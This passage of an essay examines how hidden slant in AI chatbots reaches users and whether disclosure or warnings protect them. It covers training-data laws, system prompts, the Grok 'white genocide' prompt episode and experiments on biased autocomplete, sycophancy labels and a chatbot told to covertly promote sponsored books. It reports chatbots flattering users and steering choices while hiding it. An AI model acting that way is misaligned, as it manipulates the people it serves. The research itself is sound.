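California's law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires similar but less detailed disclosures. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners of the data, a rough count of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data (text generated by a model). Days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

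Copyright was a main motive for both laws. A list of sources helps a novelist or newspaper find out whether a company took their work, but someone worried about slant needs to know what the documents say. Ceron and colleagues could measure the slant of training collections because the developers had published the documents themselves. A list of domain names might show that a model learned from a labour-history site and a business newspaper, but not what either said about general strikes or how many times the developer repeated each one during training.

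Full access to a model's training text allows stronger tests. Zuckerman describes researchers who trained a model only on C4, the open collection of web pages in which he found his own blog. They asked it questions such as which of two women taking a class, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The question gives no basis for an answer, so a consistent preference must come from the training. The model favoured Jewish characters over Muslim ones. A model trained on the *New York Times* had a smaller gap, and one trained on text from Al Jazeera had none. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial chatbot whose developer keeps the training text private.

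Most large developers keep the details of how they train their models private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their main models and how people use them. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the method, since the 2025 edition revised its indicators and included companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. But six companies that were also scored in 2024 received lower scores in 2025, including Amazon (down 2 points), OpenAI (down 14) and Mistral (down 37). Some had stopped publishing information they used to publish. Training data was among the most opaque topics.

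Individual scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose chatbots the public uses, are in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one. The index also covers some things that the two laws leave out, including the instructions companies give to the people who produce training data. Those instructions could reveal a slant more directly than a list of websites. But the index measures only openness, so a company could score 100 by publishing everything about a badly slanted model.

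### Published rules and system prompts

Neither law requires a company to explain how it wants its model to behave, but some companies do so voluntarily. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes how such principles can be used in training. A model criticises its own answers against the principles, and developers use the results as new training data. A constitution used this way helps shape the model's behaviour as well as describing it.

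These documents show how the company intends the model to behave, including how it should treat contested politics and, in some passages, users' own judgement. Outsiders can then compare the model's answers with the company's stated rules. If those rules call for balance and the chatbot flatly calls the Seattle strike unjustified, a critic can point to the rule, and the company has to either fix the answer or defend it. Without a published rule, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company intended that answer.

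Readers can't tell from a model's published rules how well its training worked. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect. A lean in the pre-training text can survive post-training, as it did in most of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied, and the rules will show no trace of it. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that systems designed to help people flourish may contain "hidden normative beliefs" and push users towards a narrow set of values. Publishing the rules exposes such beliefs only if the rules' writers recognise them as beliefs, and they are unlikely to write down an assumption they all share.

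System prompts are shorter and more specific, and in principle anyone who reads English can check them. But Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep them confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them. This can be reasonable, since someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule may find it easier to get round, and a company may not want to hand its methods to competitors. But users then tend to credit or blame the model for things that the prompt caused. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider is a third party that shapes what looks like a conversation between two. The 109 users surveyed by Neumann and colleagues overwhelmingly wanted to know more about system prompts, but the sample is small, and users who want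 disclosure might not read it.

When companies do publish their prompts, readers can see how they change. Within a few months, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions. A user whose story was refused could find the reason there. But she would not learn how much each sentence of the prompt affects the model's responses, because developers rarely report tests of this. Published prompts also cover only the company's own product, so they don't show what a publisher of school software or a trade union has told the same model to say about 1919.

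### How users discovered Grok's instruction

In May 2025, Grok's answers repeatedly included off-topic remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Zuckerman quotes an answer describing this as a claim "which I'm instructed to accept as real based on the provided facts". Users didn't need to know anything about language models to see that something was wrong, because the remarks were out of place and the answer mentioned the instruction behind them. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and it began to publish Grok's prompts.

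The instruction came to light because it was clumsy. It irritated many people and probably persuaded few of them. Suppose the same person had told Grok to accept the claim only when a user asked about South African farms, and never to mention the instruction. The answers would have been on topic. A user who knew little about South Africa would have had no reason to object, and one who knew more might have assumed the answer was an ordinary mistake. That instruction might have persuaded more people and gone unnoticed.

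Zuckerman describes another episode that is closer to the careful kind. When users asked Grok for humanity's most pressing problem, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, objected, and Grok afterwards answered low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Anyone who saw only the new answer would have found it debatable but not strange. The change became public because people could compare it with the old answer and Musk had complained openly.

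Publishing the prompts made later edits easier to follow. Neumann and colleagues traced several from one week in July 2025, after Grok had produced racist and hateful posts. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later, it added a similar line. On 15 July, it told the model to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such a record is very useful to journalists. The edits also suggest that xAI's engineers were unsure how their instructions would affect the model, so outside readers should be cautious about guessing those effects from the prompts.

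### Audits, and who defines bias

Without the developer's cooperation, an auditor can ask a model many questions, record the answers and compare them with those of other models or of people. This method detects slant from any layer, including layers the developer doesn't know about. Shu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Wikipedia was an audit of this sort, as well as a study of readers.

Zuckerman describes two more studies. The preprint *How Woke is Grok?* gave five models pairs of contradictory statements, such as that the earth is 6,000 years old and that it is billions of years old. The models had to choose one and rate the truth of each from 0 to 1. All five, including Grok, agreed on virtually everything, even though Grok's owner wanted a less "woke" model. In the other study, Mohamed Atari asked a set of models questions from the World Values Survey. Their answers were closest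 to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The models also described the "average human" as someone from these countries, though most people live elsewhere.

Audits show that a slant exists, but usually not which layer caused it. They also go out of date with each new model or prompt, and their results depend on the questions asked. A model that picks moderate answers on a questionnaire may still write lopsided history. Someone also has to decide what an unslanted answer would be. In *How Woke is Grok?*, Zuckerman describes the models' shared answers, such as that humans cause climate change and that Donald Trump is a liar, as generally in line with scientific beliefs and a liberal worldview. An auditor who scores for accuracy would count agreement on climate change as a success, while one who scores for distance from the average voter might count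 it as a slant.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts.

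The order's supporters can point to real failures, such as its leading example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's Founding Fathers, because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A government is also entitled to say what it wants to buy. But the order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and the concepts it lists under that heading include "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". Any decent account of the 1968 student protests, which Shu and colleagues used in their experiment, has to report that the students believed American universities were racist institutions. Some historians would say the students were right, and would consider an account slanted if it avoided saying so. Under the order, a developer who trained a model to say the students were right risks a charge of dogma. Each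 side thinks its own version is neutral, and measuring the models more precisely won't settle which one is.

Vendors can meet part of the order's neutrality requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specification or evaluation. This gives companies a commercial reason to document their choices, although documents sent to an agency need not be made public. The requirement covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it leaves out most latent bias. It would still allow the slant in GPT-4o's default history, for example, which nobody appears to have asked for.

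### Asking the model itself

The most natural way for a user to find out about a chatbot's training is to ask the chatbot. It will usually give a fluent answer, perhaps that it learned from a broad range of text and tries to be balanced. This answer is weak evidence, because training adjusts the numbers inside the model without leaving a record of the process that it can consult. The model generates descriptions of itself in the same way as it generates other text. Those descriptions draw on what people have written about AI systems, often earlier ones from other companies, and on what the model's developers trained it to say about itself.

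A model trained on its own constitution may be able to summarise the document accurately, but the summary describes the developer's aims, and a model with a strong bias could produce the same one. Sycophancy can also distort a model's answers about its training. A user who asks "Were you trained to favour unions?" in a suspicious tone may be told yes, while one who asks whether the model is fair to unions may be reassured that it is. If the same model can give both answers, neither is good evidence of how it was trained. A user can test for this by asking twice, suggesting the opposite expectation each time.

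The system prompt is an exception, because its text is part of the model's input when it answers. This is why Grok's remark that it was "instructed" to accept a claim was informative. But a model can misquote its prompt or invent one, and many prompts include instructions not to reveal them. Asking a chatbot why it emphasised wages is more like asking a person to explain a first impression, except that people can sometimes recall what they were looking at.

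### Why full disclosure would not predict an answer

Even if a company published all its training text, ratings, rules and system prompts, nobody could read it all. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, a person gets through about 44 million words a year, so one trillion words would take nearly 23,000 years. Software can summarise the text, but the match that Ceron and colleagues found between data and models concerned average stances on broad issues, and it may not explain the answer a reader gets to a particular question.

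Even a reader who knew a model's lean exactly could not be sure how it would answer a particular question. If a model sides with the strikers in 70% of its answers about Seattle, a reader who expects it to do so each time will be wrong three times in ten. No one can calculate in advance how an instruction to be balanced will interact with a lean in the training text. Even developers, who have all this information, must run their models to see what they do.

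This objection to disclosure is weaker than it may seem, because autonomy doesn't require prediction. Nobody can predict tomorrow's editorial from a newspaper's ownership and staff list, yet regular readers know roughly where the paper stands and read it accordingly. Premise 1 also doesn't require the user to inspect everything herself, since researchers can read a training summary and newspapers can report what they find. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* argues for building some of this checking into the technology, with provenance systems and falsifiable answers.

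So the first half of premise 3 is true of what a user can see for herself, but too strong as a claim about what she could learn from others. How much she could learn from them depends on the layer and on what gets news coverage. Outsiders can study published system prompts and open training collections closely, but for most popular chatbots they know little about the training text and less about the ratings. Grok's remarks about South Africa were covered worldwide, but few editors would run a story about a chatbot that gives the strikers' wages two paragraphs and the disruption to Seattle one.

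## Whether knowing about an AI's bias protects people from it

Premise 3 of the argument from hidden training also claims that ordinary users can't correct for the training. Suppose the woman who asked about Seattle reads in a newspaper that chatbots tend to favour strikers. To correct for this, she has to work out how far the chatbot's answer shifted her view and then shift it back by the same amount. She could shift it back too little and keep some of the slant, or shift it too far and introduce a new error.

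Nobody can observe whether a single person has corrected for an AI's bias, because nobody knows what she would have thought without the AI. Researchers therefore give one group a slanted AI system, a second group the same system with a warning, and a third group no AI. If the warned group's opinions end up closer to the third group's than the unwarned group's do, the warning helped. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, and most found that warnings did little.

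### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any effect on what someone thinks or chooses, intended or not. Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind, as when a union organiser argues for a strike. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, usually by hiding something she would have taken into account. An organiser who poses as a neutral historian is manipulating his audience even if all his facts are true. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, which makes it hard to say whether an AI with a bias that nobody chose is manipulating people.

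The distinction between persuasion, manipulation and unintended influence matters here because people defend themselves differently against each. Someone who recognises an attempt at persuasion can argue back. This is harder with manipulation, which is designed to hide the attempt, and with unintended influence, where there is no attempt to recognise.

GPT-4o's default history of the Seattle strike influenced readers without trying to persuade them. They ended up slightly more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's version, by 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would have the more liberal opinion about 54 times in 100. In further tests, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots.

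The deliberately liberal summaries moved conservatives by 0.19 points on the five-point scale, almost as much as they moved liberals, even though the text leaned against conservatives' own politics. The deliberately conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Liberals may be better at resisting, but Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with the model's own lean, which could have weakened the text. They didn't warn any group about the bias, so their experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped.

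### Biased autocomplete

Autocomplete influences people less conspicuously than a chatbot's answer because its words appear as part of the user's own writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Participants whose AI assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to argue for that answer as those without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

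Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* with two preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses they fixed in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another used a word processor in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept with the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that asked about testing among several unrelated topics, to make its purpose harder to guess.

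People who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. That result is less certain than the others because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from those who wrote alone to begin with.

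The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything, so the researchers could see how much each person's opinion changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant began an essay with "In my view", the assistant suggested saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not change.

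Few users noticed the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also disagreed that the assistant had affected their thinking or arguments.

The team therefore told some participants in the second experiment that the assistant was biased before they started writing, and told others right after they finished. Williams-Ceci expected the advance warning to help because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. Neither warning reduced the shift. The failure of the later warning is also a problem for researchers who mislead participants, since they usually rely on a debriefing to undo the effect.

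An experiment that divides 1,097 people among several groups could still have missed a small benefit from a warning. If the warning removed a quarter of a half-point shift, for example, the average would change by only about an eighth of a point. The researchers also instructed the assistant to take one side. An ordinary assistant with a latent bias would probably have less effect on any one essay, though people might use it every day. Nobody yet knows whether such effects accumulate or fade, because both experiments measured opinions only shortly after participants wrote their essays.

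Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** people adjust the opinion they report so that it agrees with what they have written.
- **Self-perception:** people work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote.
- **Biased scanning:** writing brings one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the most available ones when the survey asks for an opinion.

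The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these mechanisms, but the failed warnings seem to fit biased scanning best. Someone who knows that a biased assistant suggested a sentence has a good reason not to treat it as her own view, which should weaken the first two mechanisms. But knowing about the bias doesn't supply the arguments she never thought of. Biased scanning could also explain why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views. The weaker effect of a list of the same arguments is harder to explain this way, unless people pay more attention to arguments that appear while they are looking for words.

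### Warning labels on flattering chatbots

Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would work better if people saw it next to the biased suggestions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested something similar for sycophancy. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship.

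One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also said that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no measurable effect. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, recent legislative proposals focus on that kind of disclosure. The lack of effect is consistent with an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They knew that the answer came from an AI, but not that it was biased. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

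The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11, and they made people less inclined to use it again. But people who saw them were no more willing to apologise or otherwise mend the quarrel, and were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Under the two stronger banners, people's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Those falls could be due to chance, but they are not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity, which counted as a real effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15, and their margins of error include falls of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the data don't rule out a meaningful reduction. There is firmer evidence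 that the banners didn't meaningfully increase willingness to make amends, at least for the third banner, where the margin of error excludes a benefit of 0.15. Every participant also talked to the flattering version, so the experiment can't show how much influence a label could have removed.

If labels really do fail, it may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues also raise the possibility that people readily believe chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. A label such as "may agree with you" leaves room for that doubt because it doesn't identify which of the chatbot's remarks were flattery.

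A much smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size and adapted its tone. Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its side about as much as before. Since the disclosure always came at the halfway point, tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

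Some people even think better of an AI because of a disclaimer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short pieces of advice, some with a notice that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete. Some participants wrote that the notice made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. The group was small and highly educated, so these comments show that the reaction exists but not how common it is.

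Todkar also asked people to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings were between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer and 3.12 for texts without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. People reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, which is a good reason to measure what they do as well as what they say.

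### Steering that shoppers didn't notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people do by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book that they would receive. Without telling anyone, they marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so shoppers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing influenced them. Some people used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

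Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
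| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled their share compared with the search page. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to that chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its purpose. Those who noticed something could usually say which books it had promoted, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

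Hiding the promotion also made it less effective. The chatbot that hid its promotion sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that disclosed it. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a company has to give up some influence to hide it. But the chatbot that hid its promotion still sold many more sponsored books than the search page did.

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the standard errors are large enough that the true reduction might be anything from zero to about 12 points. This group's detection score of 35.1% is hard to interpret. People could see the word "Sponsored" on the products, so the score can't mean that most of them missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues think participants may not have connected the labels with the question about bias.

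Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of the keepers gave it up. Learning exactly which books were sponsored therefore changed some decisions. The other keepers may have been right to keep theirs, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, and on average these were no worse than the rest.

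People can also misjudge which of several sources influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to reverse their verdict. Participants' opinions shifted in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries shifted them more than positive ones. Yet participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, which Wang and colleagues call "unrecognized reliance".

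The name is only partly fair, because the reviews did have more influence when the two sources conflicted, much as the participants' ranking would suggest. The summaries had the most influence when people read them first. So participants probably underestimated the importance of order, and shoppers don't choose the order on a site like Amazon, which decides where to put the summary.

People may go along with an AI even when they know it has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI used general arguments, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 59.2% when it tailored its arguments to the participant's background and values. People who heard the tailored arguments said they felt more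 influenced, but they judged the AI no more or less correct or trustworthy.

Participants seem to have been aware of the influence without being protected from it, but they may have changed their minds for good reasons. People who do that will also say, correctly, that the conversation influenced them. The researchers chose stocks that could reasonably be ranked in several ways, so nobody can say whether the participants who changed their rankings were misled.

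### When the AI's influence corrects a false belief

AI systems can also move people towards the truth, and in some experiments they have done so with people whose minds are supposed to be hard to change. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which tailored conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The reduction lasted two months, and there is little other evidence on how long such effects persist.

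For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) surveyed Americans about six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job taken by an immigrant means one fewer for a citizen. They found that 93% of respondents agreed at least moderately with at least one claim. The researchers then had 2,144 people discuss one of the claims with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

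Each side sent three messages in the conversation. Among people who saw no warning beforehand, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. More than a third of those who had strongly agreed with the claim gave it up entirely. The model persuaded both Democrats and Republicans.

The 1.2-point fall probably overstates the AI's effect. The researchers selected people who had endorsed a claim, and some of them would have endorsed it less strongly when asked again, even without a conversation. Others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. No group answered twice without a conversation, so the size of this error is unknown. Some of the six claims also involve more than economics. For example, whether someone agrees that the government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household does, depends partly on what they think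 government is for.

It would still be odd to call these conversations harmful. The AI gave reasons, and the participants could answer them. They changed their minds largely through their own competences, in the sense used for Claire, who gave up her belief in white superiority after talking to a chatbot. But DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research in which language models used the same skill to promote conspiracy beliefs instead of reducing them.

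Someone who distrusts an AI summary and reads the original partisan article instead may get more slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias (2026)* evaluated 41,331 summaries that the AI features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet wrote of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets. The summaries were mostly accurate and less politically biased than the originals. The study didn't measure how they affected readers' opinions.

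### A warning that did reduce the influence

DiGiuseppe and Robison mainly wanted to know whether people would resist the AI if they thought it was biased against them. Before the conversation, half the participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. Half of these people also read facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only that AI systems may show some bias despite efforts to prevent it.

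Belief changed 23% less among people who saw the short warning, and 28% less among those who saw the version with Altman, than among people who saw no warning. Among those who had agreed strongly with a mistaken claim, 22.1% gave it up entirely after the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Both partisan warnings reduced the change in belief significantly more than the general notice did. If the AI didn't cause all of the original 1.2-point fall, the warnings removed an even larger share of its influence.

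The stronger warning, which was about training data and took a minute to read, led people to write more and argue more, though they still listened. This is roughly what one would hope an autonomous person would do on learning that a source may be biased, and it is the best evidence against the second half of premise 3.

But the warning didn't help them correct for the model's bias. The AI was arguing for the view of most economists, so the people who resisted it ended up further from that view than people who had read nothing. The researchers also gave the two parties opposite warnings about the same model. Both warnings drew on true facts, but a model can hardly be slanted against both parties at once on the same questions. Democrats and Republicans resisted anyway, with no significant difference between them. Participants had learned from the warnings that the AI sided with the other party,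 and they responded to it as people usually respond to political opponents.

More publicity about bias may not protect people's judgement. A Republican who hears that chatbots are "woke" and a Democrat who hears that the chatbots' owners support Trump will both become more sceptical, but neither will know which sentences in the account of the Seattle strike to doubt. They will also be less likely to believe the chatbot when it is right.

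This warning may have worked, when the ones about autocomplete didn't, because GPT-4.1 was openly arguing with people, so they had claims to dispute. An autocomplete suggestion appears as the rest of the writer's own sentence, which leaves her nothing to argue with. The partisan warnings also gave people a direction and a motive, whereas a notice that an assistant is biased may give them only a vague reason for caution. Both explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them against each other.

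The difference between the two results may also be partly statistical. The conversation about economics had a large effect, and a cut of a quarter is easier to detect in a large effect than in a small one. Salvi and colleagues' labels removed 5.7 of the 38.8 percentage points by which the persuasive chatbot beat the search page, or about 15%, with a margin of error from zero to roughly a third. DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimates for warnings, 23% and 28%, fall within that range, so the two experiments may have found similar reductions in persuasion even though only DiGiuseppe and Robison report a significant one.

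### What awareness changes

The experiments suggest that warning people about an AI system's bias reliably makes them trust it less, find it less objective and say they are less likely to use it again. The warning has a much smaller effect on their opinions and choices, and most of the AI's influence on these remains. A reasonable guess is that a label or short message reduces that influence by at most a third, but this estimate rests on two experiments with very different tasks, and the autocomplete studies found no reduction.

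Changing people's view of the tool still has some value, because someone who trusts a chatbot less may ask it fewer questions and so be influenced less. A single-session experiment would not show this effect. But people could also assume that their new scepticism keeps them safe. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels may give users, and presumably legislators, a false sense of protection.

One objection is that the participants knew too little for the experiments to test whether awareness protects people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, raises the possibility that people in the autocomplete experiments didn't understand the technology. A one-sentence banner teaches people little, and an engineer who has trained language models might resist the bias better. The evidence on expertise is sparse. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who knew less about investing seemed more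 susceptible to the AI's advice, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and concerned knowledge of stocks, not of AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the effect of their warnings depended on how much people said they knew about the topic.

Even the engineer would have the same problem as the woman who read about chatbots in her newspaper. The engineer might know that a model leans towards strikers without knowing what she would have thought if she had never asked it. Mor Naaman, who took part in the autocomplete research, deals with this by writing down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he can compare them with what he thinks afterwards. This only works for subjects he already has thoughts about, and most people who ask about the Seattle general strike have none.

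A second source is likely to help them more than a warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who read an AI summary first still changed their minds when they read the customers' own reviews, but people who read the reviews first didn't change their minds when they read the summary. The reviews included information that the summary had left out, which a warning label doesn't provide. So premise 3 is close to true for someone who reads a single AI answer and knows only that it may be biased, but it is much less convincing for someone who also reads a history of the strike.

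## Over-reliance and the handing over of judgement

Readers may weigh a biased answer but discount it too little. People also accept AI answers without weighing them, which is sometimes sensible, as it is with a calculator. Over-reliance means accepting AI output, or delegating a decision to AI, when the AI is not reliable enough to justify doing so.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. Either can occur without the other. Someone in a hurry may use an answer she doesn't trust, which might help explain why warning labels on flattering chatbots lowered trust without clearly changing how people saw their quarrels. People can also rely on a system too little, for instance by ignoring its good advice because they once saw it make a mistake.

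Researchers often measure over-reliance by counting the wrong answers people accept, but this count can include reasonable reliance and miss unwarranted reliance. If a system calculates the right dose of a drug in 999 of 1,000 cases, a nurse who follows it in the remaining case accepts a wrong answer, even though relying on the system was reasonable. Someone who buys shares on a chatbot's tip may make money even though they had no good reason to buy. Personal advice has no agreed right answers, so Ibrahim and colleagues expect over-reliance to be harder to detect there and potentially more consequential.

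### Neighbouring notions

Four other notions overlap with over-reliance. The table applies all five to a pharmacist who uses an AI system to check for harmful drug interactions.

| Notion | Meaning | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output, or delegating a decision to AI, when its reliability does not warrant it | She accepts an all-clear for a new drug without any evidence that the system handles new drugs well |
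| Automation bias | The tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence | She remembers a patient who reacted badly to the same combination, but goes with the all-clear |
| Cognitive offloading | Using a tool to reduce mental work | She looks interactions up instead of memorising them |
| Deskilling | Losing an ability through lack of practice | After five years, she can't spot a dangerous pair herself |
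| Deference | Taking a source's word for something | She accepts the all-clear without seeing the evidence behind it |

Only over-reliance is a mistake by definition. Saving passwords on a computer is cognitive offloading, and few people would be better off memorising them. Deskilling can also be worthwhile, as it was for sailors who stopped navigating by the stars once they had GPS. But the pharmacist needs her skill to notice when the system fails, so if she loses it, she is more likely to over-rely on the system later. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on endoscopy which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

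Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, think it is legitimate to treat an AI as an authority on a task if the user understands what it does. For example, a researcher can have a chatbot summarise articles she has chosen, as long as she knows it doesn't verify them and she checks the summary against the originals. They suspect that many people defer with much less understanding, and cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to verify them. But a low click rate doesn't prove over-reliance, since someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to click.

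### Experiments with wrong answers

Lawyers once submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Such incidents show that even professionals accept wrong answers from AI, but to measure how often people do so, researchers have to control when the AI is wrong.

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with an explanation each time.

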